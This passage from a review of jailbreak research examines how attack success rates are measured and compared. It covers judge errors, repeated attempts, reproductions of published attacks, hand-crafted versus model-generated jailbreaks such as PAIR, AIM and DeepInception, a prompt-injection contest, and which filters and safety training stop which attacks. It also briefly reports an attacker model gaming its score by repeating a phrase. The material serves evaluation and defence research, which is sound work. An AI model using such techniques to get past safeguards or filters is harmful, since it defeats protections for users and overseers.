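To test the rubric, Souly and colleagues had five people rate each of 1,361 replies and took the median as the correct score. The table shows how much several judges overestimated these scores on average, on a 0 to 1 scale. It also shows how closely each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks used on GPT-3.5 matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

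| Judge | Average overestimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 0.484 | −0.394 |
| PAIR's judge | 0.152 | 0.249 |
| OpenAI moderation filter | −0.161 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 0.012 | 0.846 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned model | −0.023 | 0.900 |

The keyword rule's negative correlation is a more serious problem than its inflated scores, because it means the rule tended to give higher scores to jailbreaks that people rated lower. If a judge inflated every score equally, researchers could still use it to find the best jailbreak. The last row shows a small open model that Souly and colleagues trained on the rubric's scores so that researchers could run the judge on their own hardware.

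These replies came from 17 jailbreaks, mostly hand-crafted prompts and simple transformations such as translation. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested judges on replies obtained with PAIR, GCG and other automated attacks, and the judges performed much worse. People labelled 6,642 of the replies that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT model had classified as harmful. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or about 22%, even though their definition of harm included partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work.

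The paper then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, for example, scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Taking a vote among the judges does not reliably fix this, because sometimes nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

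The near-chance accuracy applies only to difficult cases. One judge had already labeled every reply in the sample harmful, so the sample excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify and make up most of the output in such tests. Still, the results show that a judge's agreement with people in one validation study can be a poor predictor of its accuracy on the output of a different attack.

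### How judge errors change the rate

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of successful attacks that the judge detects, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate for one attempt per request:

$$\text{measured ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge correctly labels 90% of the successes but mislabels 10% of the failures as successes. It counts 90 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures, so the measured success rate is 18% instead of 10%. Although the judge is right 90% of the time, half of the successes it reports are false. If a defence halved the true rate to 5%, the measured rate would only fall to 14%, and even if the target model never complied, the measured rate would be 10%.

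If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can recover the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{measured ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}=\frac{0.18-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=0.10$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the share of reported successes that are genuine. In the example this gives 9%, which is slightly too low because it omits the successes the judge missed.

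A judge's errors can vary with the target, so using the same judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two targets and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. On the first target, the judge detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, those rates are 90% and 30%. The paper also cites a report that rule-based and GPT-4 judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe replies for harmful ones, an error that was rare on other models.

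### Eight attacks under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the choice of judge can matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. They judged the responses with a keyword rule, a trained classifier, and Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric, with a score above 0.5 counting as success.

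The attacks included PAIR, GCG, prompts based on Zeng and colleagues' persuasion techniques, and translation into four languages with little training data, such as Zulu. DeepInception puts the request inside a science-fiction template, and the in-context attack puts 20 examples of harmful answers before the request. AutoDAN here is the version that evolves human-written prompts. In the rewriting attack, the target model itself rephrases the request. The table gives each attack's success rate over 150 cases, with the three targets combined.

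| Attack | Keyword rule | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| PAIR | 91.3 | 46.0 | 20.7 |
| Rewriting | 88.0 | 15.3 | 22.7 |
| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| GCG | 66.0 | 21.3 | 26.7 |
| AutoDAN | 63.3 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| In-context examples | 14.0 | 1.3 | 15.3 |
| No attack | 12.7 | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under the keyword rule and the classifier but last under the rubric. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no answer. Souly and colleagues also got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies when they tried to reproduce a published 43% success rate for translation attacks on GPT-4.

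The keyword rule can also miss successes. It passed 92% of the persuasion attacks on Vicuna, while Qwen3 passed all of them. On the other four requests, every candidate reply contained a refusal phrase, but Qwen3 judged at least one reply to each specific and convincing. The classifier rejected every DeepInception reply but passed far more translations than the rubric did, so it is not simply a stricter version of the rubric.

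Part of the disagreement comes from how the test chose among several replies to the same request. The keyword rule recorded a success if any reply lacked a refusal phrase. The classifier scored one reply picked by a separate model, and Qwen3's result was the highest score it gave any reply, so the judges didn't always assess the same text. Nobody had checked Qwen3's verdicts against independent human labels in this setting, so the last column is not necessarily the correct one.

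Qwen3-30B wrote the persuasive prompts, judged PAIR's attempts during the search, and graded the final results of both attacks. An attack guided by a model can become tuned to what that model scores highly, including its mistakes, so the final grade is no longer independent. Persuasion's lead under Qwen3 therefore needs confirmation from another judge. Using the same model to guide and grade PAIR gave it no obvious advantage, though, because it scored lower under Qwen3 than under the classifier.

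### Attempts, runs and random seeds

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts. In the main test, the rewriting attack ran five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64% of requests, while DeepInception had one attempt and succeeded on 32%. With only one such search, rewriting fell to 16%, while DeepInception rose to 66% with five attempts. Running fewer searches also reduced the variety of starting points, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

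Published comparisons can also give one method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported success rates of 89% for its new method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies per request under various settings and chose the best, while GCG had one reply. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is about 98%.

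In a repeat of the experiment, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% at most settings, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made success less likely on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. Over 49 tries, those small chances produced many more successful requests. AdvPrompter's success rate is higher with ten attempts (ASR@10) than with one (ASR@1) for the same reason. Pooling results across models, as in Hagendorff and colleagues' 97.14% figure, adds still more chances to succeed.

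An attack that gets many tries needs to beat the unchanged request given the same number of tries. On 160 requests to Llama 2, Chouldechova and colleagues reached an 83% success rate without any jailbreak by sampling 50 replies to each request at a high temperature. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on the same model with about as many tries, but a different judge scored the replies.

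Extra attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it has a 1% chance of marking each failed attempt as a success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false success in 50 failed attempts is $1-0.99^{50}$, or about 39.5%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack, which can send up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest measured ASR but the lowest after correction for false positives. For each request, the paper recommends collecting several replies that the judge labels harmful instead of stopping at the first.

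However, judge errors don't explain all the successes that come from repeating a request. Nguyen and colleagues sent each of their 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 100 times at temperature 0.8. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80% and Qwen3 for 50%. After reading the replies informally, the researchers put the figure at about 42%. All three judges had recorded no successes when the model answered each request once, so a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

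Repeated attempts within one run don't show how much the result would change if the researchers reran the whole attack. A fixed random seed helps others reproduce a run, but it doesn't show whether that run was typical. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment and make no claims of statistical significance. Even without variation between runs, a rate near 50% measured on 50 independent requests has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5.5 points for 313 requests.

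### Duplicate and harmless requests

A large set of requests gives less information than its size suggests if many of them are nearly the same. AdvBench is a popular set of 520 requests written by a language model, and Souly and colleagues found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions. One way past a target's refusal on that subject could therefore count as 24 successes. If researchers train an attacker model on part of such a set and test it on the rest, near-duplicates can also make the test easier than it appears. Nguyen and colleagues used a 50-request subset of AdvBench chosen to remove duplicates, but the smaller number of requests widens the margin of error.

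Other requests are impossible to answer or aren't harmful. One set asks for a medical diagnosis without listing any symptoms, and another asks for classified information that a model presumably doesn't have. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a set of 160 requests that includes one for tips on using adult dating apps. Target models answered 31% to 52% of that set without any jailbreak. Of ten requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities, one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high ASR on such requests partly measures how often a model answers questions it is allowed to answer.

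For the StrongREJECT set, Souly and colleagues selected 313 requests that leading models refused and that had verifiable answers. A person with internet access could answer each one within an hour. Choosing such requests makes replies easier to grade but leaves out tasks that require rare expertise, where a capable model might help an attacker most.

### Reproducing thirty attacks

Published attacks can be hard to repeat because papers omit details of the procedure. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language model agents that read a paper, write its attack as code and check the code against the paper. The system reproduced 30 attacks, 22 with the original code available and eight from the paper alone. The researchers chose one target model per attack and matched the published test as closely as they could, using GPT-4o as the judge when the original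 judge was a person or otherwise impractical to use.

The table shows PAIR, TAP and the six attacks with gaps of more than ten percentage points.

| Attack | How it disguises the request | Published ASR (%) | Reproduced ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Scenario or role-play | 62.0 | 64.0 | +2.0 |
| TAP | Scenario or role-play | 94.0 | 86.0 | −8.0 |
| SATA-MLM | Masked words to reconstruct | 68.0 | 88.0 | +20.0 |
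| SATA-ELP | Masked words to reconstruct | 48.0 | 64.4 | +16.4 |
| JailExpert | Combination of strategies | 76.0 | 90.0 | +14.0 |
| ReNeLLM | Scenario or role-play | 58.9 | 72.4 | +13.5 |
| SCP | Scenario or role-play | 91.8 | 80.0 | −11.8 |
| ISA | Rephrasing | 72.0 | 56.0 | −16.0 |

Across all 30 attacks, the reproduced rate averaged only 0.26 points above the published one because overshoots and undershoots cancelled out. The average absolute gap was about six points. Part of the close agreement also comes from the procedure. When a reproduction fell more than ten points short, another agent looked for the fault and tried to repair it, but reproductions that came out too high were not checked in this way.

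An unexpectedly high rate can also mean that the new code differs from the original attack. SATA-MLM had a higher success rate in the reproduction partly because the new code retried failed generations more effectively. Fang and colleagues tested five attacks both with and without the original code. The mean ASR was 66.5% from the papers alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one complicated multi-turn attack, access to the code raised the ASR by 48.6 percentage points. Details such as default settings and retry rules can affect the measured rate as much as the idea in the paper does.

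Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten targets, using the same requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94% and averaged 29.5%. TAP had reached 86% when reproduced on GPT-4o, but it was one of six attacks that never succeeded on GPT-5.1. A published rate that can be reproduced is therefore not necessarily a good prediction for another target.

### Jailbreaks that make the answer worse

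A jailbreak can get a model to answer but also lower the quality of its answer. To separate these effects, Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreaks on a model with its safety training removed. Since the model would have answered anyway, any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with the same jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality or accuracy of the answers.

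In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the loss using questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or mathematics questions, then jailbroke them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention subjects such as bombs, so that the model's own safety training would make it refuse. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they kept only those the model could solve when the text was about harmless things such as unicorns instead.

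The tax is the fraction of the original accuracy that the jailbreak loses, counting only replies in which the model gave an answer:

$$\text{jailbreak tax}=\frac{\text{original accuracy}-\text{accuracy after jailbreak}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 45%, the jailbreak tax is 50%. The tax reached 92% on mathematics for attacks that substantially rewrite the prompt, such as PAIR and TAP. An attack that leaves the question unchanged and puts dozens or hundreds of example answers before it reduced accuracy only slightly. Safety training can't explain the large losses, because some jailbreaks recovered nearly all of the model's original ability.

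In contrast, Souly and colleagues found PAIR and persuasive prompts to be the most effective of their 37 jailbreaks, even though their score, StrongREJECT, includes answer quality. This is compatible with Nikolić and colleagues' finding that PAIR reduces accuracy, because they checked whether answers were correct, while an incorrect answer can score well on StrongREJECT if it looks specific and convincing. Rewriting a mathematics problem can also easily spoil it, since losing one number changes the answer. PAIR may reduce accuracy less on requests that don't depend on exact wording, but these experiments don't establish how much less.

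### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues compare mismatched ASRs to a medical trial that sets two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another. To rule out this kind of mistake, a report needs to state:

- what counts as success, including any score threshold, and whether the rate is a share of replies or of requests with at least one success;
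- how many replies the target gave per request, how many separate searches the attack ran, when it stopped, and how much other computation it used;
- how often the unchanged request succeeds with the same settings and number of replies;
- which judge made the final decision, which replies it saw, and whether it also guided the attack;
- how often that judge errs in each direction, separately for each target and attack;
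- the exact requests, the target's version and settings, and the variation between complete runs.

When two reports disclose all of this, readers can see whether their success rates measure different things. Researchers also need to keep the individual prompts, replies and verdicts, because they usually can't correct the rates later from totals alone.

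## Generated and hand-crafted jailbreaks compared directly

The meaning of "hand-crafted" varies among studies that compare hand-crafted and generated jailbreaks. Some use old prompts from forums, some use templates that researchers designed, and some let people try new prompts on a live system.

### Forum prompts and automated attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models from 2023 and 2024. It used 160 questions, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results. The hand-crafted attacks were the three prompts with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing website. One of them, AIM, is a role-play prompt, and the other two supposedly put the model into a "developer mode".

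The table shows the average ASR in per cent for most of the attacks with no defences, with Meta's Prompt Guard (a small classifier that screens inputs), and with eight defences at once.

| Attack | Source of the wording | No defence | Prompt Guard | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Person | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Devmoderanti | Person | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Devmode v2 | Person | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| LAA | Human template plus random search | 87 | 0 | 0 |
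| AutoDAN | Human prompts, evolved by an algorithm | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| GPTFuzzer | Human templates, altered by a model | 58 | 1 | 0 |
| Masterkey | Human templates, reworded by a model | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| DrAttack | Model splits up and rewords the request | 63 | 57 | 36 |
| TAP | Model | 65 | 59 | 19 |
| PAIR | Model | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| AdvPrompter | Model | 34 | 29 | 4 |
| COLD | Gradient search | 45 | 39 | 17 |
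| GCG | Gradient search | 57 | 12 | 2 |

AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, COLD and GCG ran only on the five open models, so their averages are not directly comparable with the others.

Without defences, AIM did about as well as PAIR and TAP on average, but its success rate varied much more between models. On GPT-3.5, GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and PaLM 2, AIM averaged 87%, compared with 78% for PAIR and 76% for TAP. On Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, AIM never succeeded, while PAIR and TAP stayed between 41% and 47%. PAIR and TAP could revise each prompt up to 50 times, whereas AIM is a fixed text.

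Without any attack, the questions succeeded 42% of the time on average. On Llama 3 they succeeded 39% of the time, but adding one of the forum prompts reduced this to between 0% and 2%. Chu and colleagues think that Llama 3 and 3.1 detect the jailbreak prompt as well as the harmful question. AdvPrompter's 34% was also below the 40% average for plain questions on the same five models.

The high rate for plain questions comes mainly from six of the 16 categories, such as political campaigning and failing to disclose the use of AI. Averaged over these six, plain questions succeeded 85% of the time and the attacks 67%. On the other ten categories, plain questions succeeded 15% of the time and the attacks 46%. The overall averages therefore understate how much a jailbreak helps with requests that models normally refuse. On Llama 3.1, for example, PAIR succeeded on half of the questions about illegal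 activities, while the plain questions and all three forum prompts always failed. The category has only ten questions, so the exact figure is uncertain.

### Why the forum prompts were easy to block

Prompt Guard alone stopped nearly every attack built on a human-written template, including LAA, which was the most successful attack when no defences were running. It lowered the success rates of PAIR and TAP by only a few percentage points. With all eight defences running, PAIR succeeded on 16% of questions and TAP on 19%. Some of these successes may be answers to questions in the permissive categories, which need no jailbreak.

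Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. Prompts that start from the same few templates resemble one another and differ from ordinary user messages, so a classifier can learn to recognise them. They are also much longer than a plain question, which averaged about 15 tokens. The three forum prompts averaged more than 670 tokens, and the prompts produced by each method that starts from such prompts averaged more than 300. PAIR's and TAP's prompts were much shorter.

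The weakness seems to come from reusing text, whether a person or a model wrote it. ChatGPT rewrites GPTFuzzer's templates, but Prompt Guard blocked the rewritten versions almost as completely as the originals. Avoiding templates isn't enough either, since AdvPrompter starts without one and its success rate fell to 4% with all eight defences in place.

These results are weak evidence of how well a prompt that a person writes today would work, because the three forum prompts were famous and a filter's developers could easily have trained it on them. A new prompt written to get past Prompt Guard would test human skill much better, but *JailbreakRadar* doesn't include one.

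### Templates designed by researchers

*EquaCode* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) compares eight "automated" attacks with eight "manual" ones on six models, using 520 requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The manual attacks are mostly fixed procedures that researchers designed, such as encoding the request or presenting it as a programming task. Liang and colleagues ran their own attack, EquaCode, and took the other results from an earlier paper.

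They conclude that manual attacks typically have higher success rates. Across the six models, the manual attacks averaged about 42% and the automated ones about 28%. But half of the automated attacks are token or gradient searches, and three of those averaged less than 9%. The four in which a language model rewrites the prompt (PAIR, TAP, GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM) averaged about 42%, the same as the manual attacks.

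Success rates also varied much more within each group than between the two groups. Average rates ranged from 4% to 79% for the manual attacks and from 27% to 64% for the four model-written attacks. The best manual attacks clearly outperformed the best generated ones, with EquaCode at 79% and FlipAttack at 75%, compared with 64% for ReNeLLM. On Llama-3.1-405B, FlipAttack reached 27.5% and EquaCode 17.9%, while no automated attack exceeded 3.3%. A good manual attack can therefore beat a general automated search, but most of the manual attacks in the comparison did not.

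*EquaCode* classifies ReNeLLM as automated in its results but as manual in its description of the experiment. Counting it as manual in the results would raise the manual average and lower the automated one.

### An older test with an unreliable judge

*Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao, 2025) compared human-written prompts, AutoDAN, GCG and TAP using 1,200 prompts from a benchmark of harmful questions. The targets were older models (Phi-2, Llama-2-7B-Chat, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), so the results are mainly of historical interest.

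The human-written prompts, taken from Reddit and a jailbreak-sharing website, succeeded 7% of the time on Phi-2, 1.5% on Llama-2, 2% on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4. TAP succeeded 3% of the time on Llama-2. The prompts it developed there succeeded more often on the other models, with 9.5% on Phi-2, 7.5% on GPT-3.5 and 9.5% on GPT-4. TAP never attacked those three models directly, so it had none of the feedback it normally uses.

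In Downey-Webb and colleagues' tests, TAP appears to be more than twice as effective as the human-written prompts on GPT-4, but the judge was too unreliable to establish this. Its verdicts on GPT-4 matched human labels in 70% of the human-written cases and only 40% of the TAP cases. The reported agreement rates are all multiples of 10%, so each may come from as few as ten replies. The paper also gives two different rates for GCG on GPT-3.5, 0.5% in one table and 15.5% in another. It therefore provides little evidence of how well either kind of attack works.

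### People attacking live systems

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues organised a contest in which more than 500 people attacked AI agents across 40 challenges for $20,000 in prizes. The task was prompt injection through material that the agent reads, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks. Contestants wrote and submitted one text at a time, and saw the agent's reasoning and actions before trying again.

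The automated method was an evolutionary search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new attacks based on earlier ones. The search used the target's response and a second model's score from 1 to 10 as feedback. It could send up to 800 queries in each scenario (a combination of task, model and defence).

The contest and the search shared 29 scenarios. In each one, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Nasr and colleagues take this as evidence that automated methods cannot yet replace human red-teaming.

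The 100% figure combines the efforts of many people, usually a few hundred per scenario, whereas the search ran only once. If each of 200 people had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 98% of the time.

More runs would also help the search. If each run had an independent 69% chance of success in every scenario, three runs would succeed at least once in about 97% of scenarios. The real gain would probably be smaller because some scenarios are harder than others, but Nasr and colleagues say results varied greatly between runs, and they expect restarts to help significantly.

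They also compare the search with the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them did roughly as well as one run of the search, succeeding in 75% of scenarios, about two more than the search did. The other two did worse than the search. This comparison is also uneven, because people chose how much effort to put into each scenario.

Nasr and colleagues report that people used queries more efficiently than the search did, but the query limit appears to apply to each person separately. If 200 people each send 50 queries, the target receives 10,000, far more than the search's limit of 800.

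The success rate per submission is not a good measure of human ability either. Against GPT-5 Mini with one of the defences, 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions worked. That rate includes beginners and people who may have used scripts to send many submissions. The scoring also rewarded short prompts, so contestants who had already succeeded had a reason to try shorter versions that might fail. In another scenario, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash behind a filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who took part and what they had already learned.

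### What people contribute

The contest shows that people can find attacks that one run of a good search misses. One likely reason is that they try different ideas. The search's output mostly used known techniques: encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system messages. Nasr and colleagues saw no completely new strategy in it.

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied how 92 people with varied backgrounds create jailbreaks. Even inexperienced participants succeeded, and some found patterns missing from the researchers' classification of 448 prompts from the internet. That classification had only ten patterns, and new ones were probably easier to find then than they are now. Still, the result suggests that a large and varied group can be useful even if most of its members are not experts.

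The same researchers built an AI assistant that repeatedly altered a prompt and tested it on the target. It turned 729 of 766 failed prompts (about 95%) into successful ones. This is strong evidence that automated revision can make failed prompts work, but it doesn't show that the assistant is better than a person at this. A fair comparison would also give people the 766 prompts and the same number of tries.

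In the user study that inspired the assistant, participants sometimes had help from AI. So an attack by a person, like a generated one, can combine text from people and language models.

### Speed, coverage and cost

Automation has a clearer advantage in the amount of testing it can do. Nasr and colleagues ran their search on 80 scenarios for each of 32 combinations of model and defence, or up to 2,560 scenarios. The human contest had 40 challenges and awarded about $500 in prize money per challenge, not counting the time of the organisers and contestants.

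In *JailbreakRadar*, PAIR took an average of 701 minutes for the 160 questions, or a little over four minutes per question. TAP took 772 minutes and GPTFuzzer 338. AdvPrompter took about 40 minutes once trained, or 1,324 minutes including training. These times depend partly on the speed of commercial services, so they are only a rough guide.

Chu and colleagues count the time for the forum prompts as zero because the prompts already existed. That is reasonable for an attacker who copies one, but not for a comparison of how quickly people and models can create attacks, because some forum users spent months refining their prompts.

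Hand-designed templates also take few resources to use once written. Liang and colleagues say that manual attacks typically need no GPU and few queries, and EquaCode sends only one query per request. FlipAttack is an exception because an attacker has to test its 16 variants to find the best one for each model. These figures exclude the work of inventing a template.

The easiest option depends on how many requests the attacker has and whether the target changes. Reusing an existing template that still works takes almost no effort. If it stops working, an attacker can run PAIR again in minutes, while a person may have to think of a new approach. For a developer who wants to test every new version of a model, the ability to generate new jailbreaks quickly matters more than a few percentage points of ASR.

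### The human work inside generated attacks

People contribute to generated attacks in several ways, most obviously by writing the starting templates. GPTFuzzer, Masterkey and AutoDAN all depend on human-written jailbreaks, and GPTFuzzer needed far fewer queries on Llama-2 when it started from good ones.

PAIR and TAP start without a template, and *JailbreakRadar* classifies them that way. But people wrote the instructions that tell the attacker model which approaches to try. Both PAIR and the attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' experiments did worse when such instructions were cut down.

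Knowledge of the defence is another factor. Nasr and colleagues also trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning. They gave it the section of each defence's paper that explains how the defence works, and designed a separate scoring function for each defence. When the defence was a filter, the attacker model in the evolutionary search received the filter's verdict and confidence score. Human contestants could see the agent's reasoning but did not know whether a defence was present. The human and automated attackers therefore had different information as well as different amounts of time.

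People also have to check that the attacks are real. During training against one defence, Nasr and colleagues' attacker model learned to repeat a phrase many times because this made the target more likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed little about the defence. The researchers manually verified the attacks they reported.

Studies that compare "human" and "automated" attacks are therefore often comparing two ways of using human work. A forum prompt is one person's idea in fixed words, while PAIR's instructions give a model general ideas to adapt to each request. The results show that language models are good at this adaptation, but are much weaker evidence that models can replace the people who design the procedure.

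### Which kind is more reliable

A good hand-crafted prompt can still be the better choice for an attack that uses a single message. AIM succeeded on 99% of questions to GPT-3.5, 100% to DeepSeek-V3 and 88% to PaLM 2. No attack worded by a language model did better on any of those three models, even with up to 50 revisions. But AIM failed completely on Llama 3, so an attacker would need to know in advance that the target is vulnerable. GPTFuzzer's best template beat all the human-written templates it started from, but only after a long search. Neither result compares a new human-written prompt with a new generated one.

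Fixed prompts are also easier to repeat, since anyone can send the same text again. A search may produce a different prompt each time or find none, as the variation between Nasr and colleagues' runs suggests. Fixed prompts keep this advantage only while the target model stays the same. Chu and colleagues repeated their attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks for seven months in 2024, and a model update in February largely stopped the forum prompts. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer were more stable.

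Neither generated nor hand-crafted jailbreaks consistently transfer better. Chu and colleagues developed prompts against Vicuna and tried them on the other eight models. TAP's prompts succeeded 54% of the time and PAIR's 40%, the same as the plain questions. On the same eight models, AIM averaged 57% and the other two forum prompts about 37% each. AIM probably became popular because it worked on ChatGPT, so some of these targets were not really new to it. Transfer also matters less for PAIR, which can attack a new target directly.

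Whether generated or hand-crafted attacks work better against defences depends on whether the people writing prompts can adapt to those defences. PAIR and TAP were far better than old forum prompts at getting past the eight defences in *JailbreakRadar*. In the contest, where people could keep trying new prompts, they collectively did better than an automated search, and one person alone did slightly better than the search. However, the contest tested prompt injection rather than jailbreaking, and Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks on jailbreak defences had no human competitors.

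A fair comparison of jailbreaks would give people and attacker models the same requests, feedback and information about the defences. It would count all the queries from a group of people and allow the automated attack the same total, with restarts counted. It would also let both sides hold a conversation with the target, because fixed prompts and single submissions leave out much of what a skilled person can do.

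## What filters, safety training and model updates do to generated prompts

A defence relies on signs of an attack, such as improbable wording, harmful content, resemblance to known attacks or a long series of attempts. Generated prompts differ from token-search suffixes and forum templates in most of these respects, so a defence that stops one kind of attack may do little against another.

### Five places to intervene

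*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review with its own experiments, classifies defences by where they act. Pre-filters screen the prompt before the target model receives it. System-prompt defences add safety instructions to the target's standing instructions, and fine-tuning changes its weights. Intra-process defences monitor or steer the target while it writes. Post-filters check or rewrite the finished answer.

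They tested five defences, one at a time, on the open models Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Self-Reminder puts a safety reminder in the system prompt. Llama Guard is a classifier that screens the text of the prompt, while Hidden State Guard reads the target's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt. Aligner has a second model rewrite the answer, and Circuit Breaker is a form of fine-tuning. If an attack has success rate $\alpha$ without the defence and $\alpha_d$ with it, the defence success rate is

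$$\frac{\alpha-\alpha_d}{\alpha}$$

Llama Guard lowered PAIR's success rate on Mistral from 79.5% to 60%, for example, so its score is about 25%. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for six attacks in which a language model writes or rewrites the prompt. Each cell gives the figure for Mistral first, then Llama.

| Attack | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit Breaker |
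|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 15 / 78 | 25 / 0 | 96 / 97 | 12 / 15 | 47 / 76 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 53 / 99 | 31 / 0 | 99 / 100 | 25 / 61 | 83 / 90 |
| Persuasion | 1 / 94 | 33 / 36 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 33 | 68 / 96 |
| ReNeLLM | 37 / 79 | 59 / 27 | 99 / 100 | 32 / 58 | 69 / 61 |
| GPTFuzzer | 70 / 93 | 98 / 96 | 99 / 100 | 85 / 72 | 97 / 87 |
| ActorBreaker (multi-turn) | 15 / 62 | 21 / 52 | 32 / 46 | 65 / 2 | 63 / 24 |
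| Added delay (seconds) | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 29.7 | 0.2 |

Llama Guard stopped nearly all of GPTFuzzer's successful prompts, but on Llama it stopped none of PAIR's or AutoDAN-Turbo's. Prompt Guard showed the same contrast in *JailbreakRadar*, probably because GPTFuzzer's prompts reuse familiar templates. Self-Reminder worked far better on Llama than on Mistral, which Xu and colleagues attribute to Mistral's weaker safety training.

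Hidden State Guard appears almost perfect except against ActorBreaker, but its scores are hard to judge without a rate of false refusals. Xu and colleagues tested harmless use only with mathematics, logic and questions about the NFL (the American football league), and found that the guard caused little or no loss of accuracy. Those questions look nothing like attacks, so the test doesn't show how often the guard would block harmless questions that do, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

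### Perplexity filters

The filter in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* rejected any prompt with a higher perplexity than the highest value among plain harmful requests, and it caught every suffix from an ordinary token search. A second version scored the prompt in windows of ten tokens, so fluent text around a short stretch of gibberish couldn't lower the score. When the search also optimized for low perplexity, its suffixes almost always passed the first filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

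Ordinary users write improbable text too, and these filters flagged about one in ten harmless prompts. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) cites a 2023 finding by Alon and Kamfonas that filtering on perplexity alone can produce many false positives. The check takes little compute because it needs only one pass over the prompt.

Perplexity filters do not detect fluent jailbreaks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested five thresholds on such prompts, and the perplexity check flagged none of the 3,000 records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. A separate rule in the same defence, which uses a ratio of tokens, filtered out another 803. Lowering the perplexity threshold would not solve the problem, because fluent jailbreaks can be at least as probable as ordinary messages.

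SmoothLLM, another defence designed to stop token-search attacks, sends the target several slightly altered copies of the prompt. A GCG suffix depends on its exact characters and usually stops working when some of them change, while a prompt in ordinary prose still means much the same. *Against The Achilles' Heel* reports that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%.

Wei, Shang and Bai (2026), in *Evolving Security in LLMs*, tested SmoothLLM, Llama Guard 3 and goal prioritisation, which adds a safety instruction to the prompt. The table shows the attack success rate under each defence, averaged over ten models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures describe older models.

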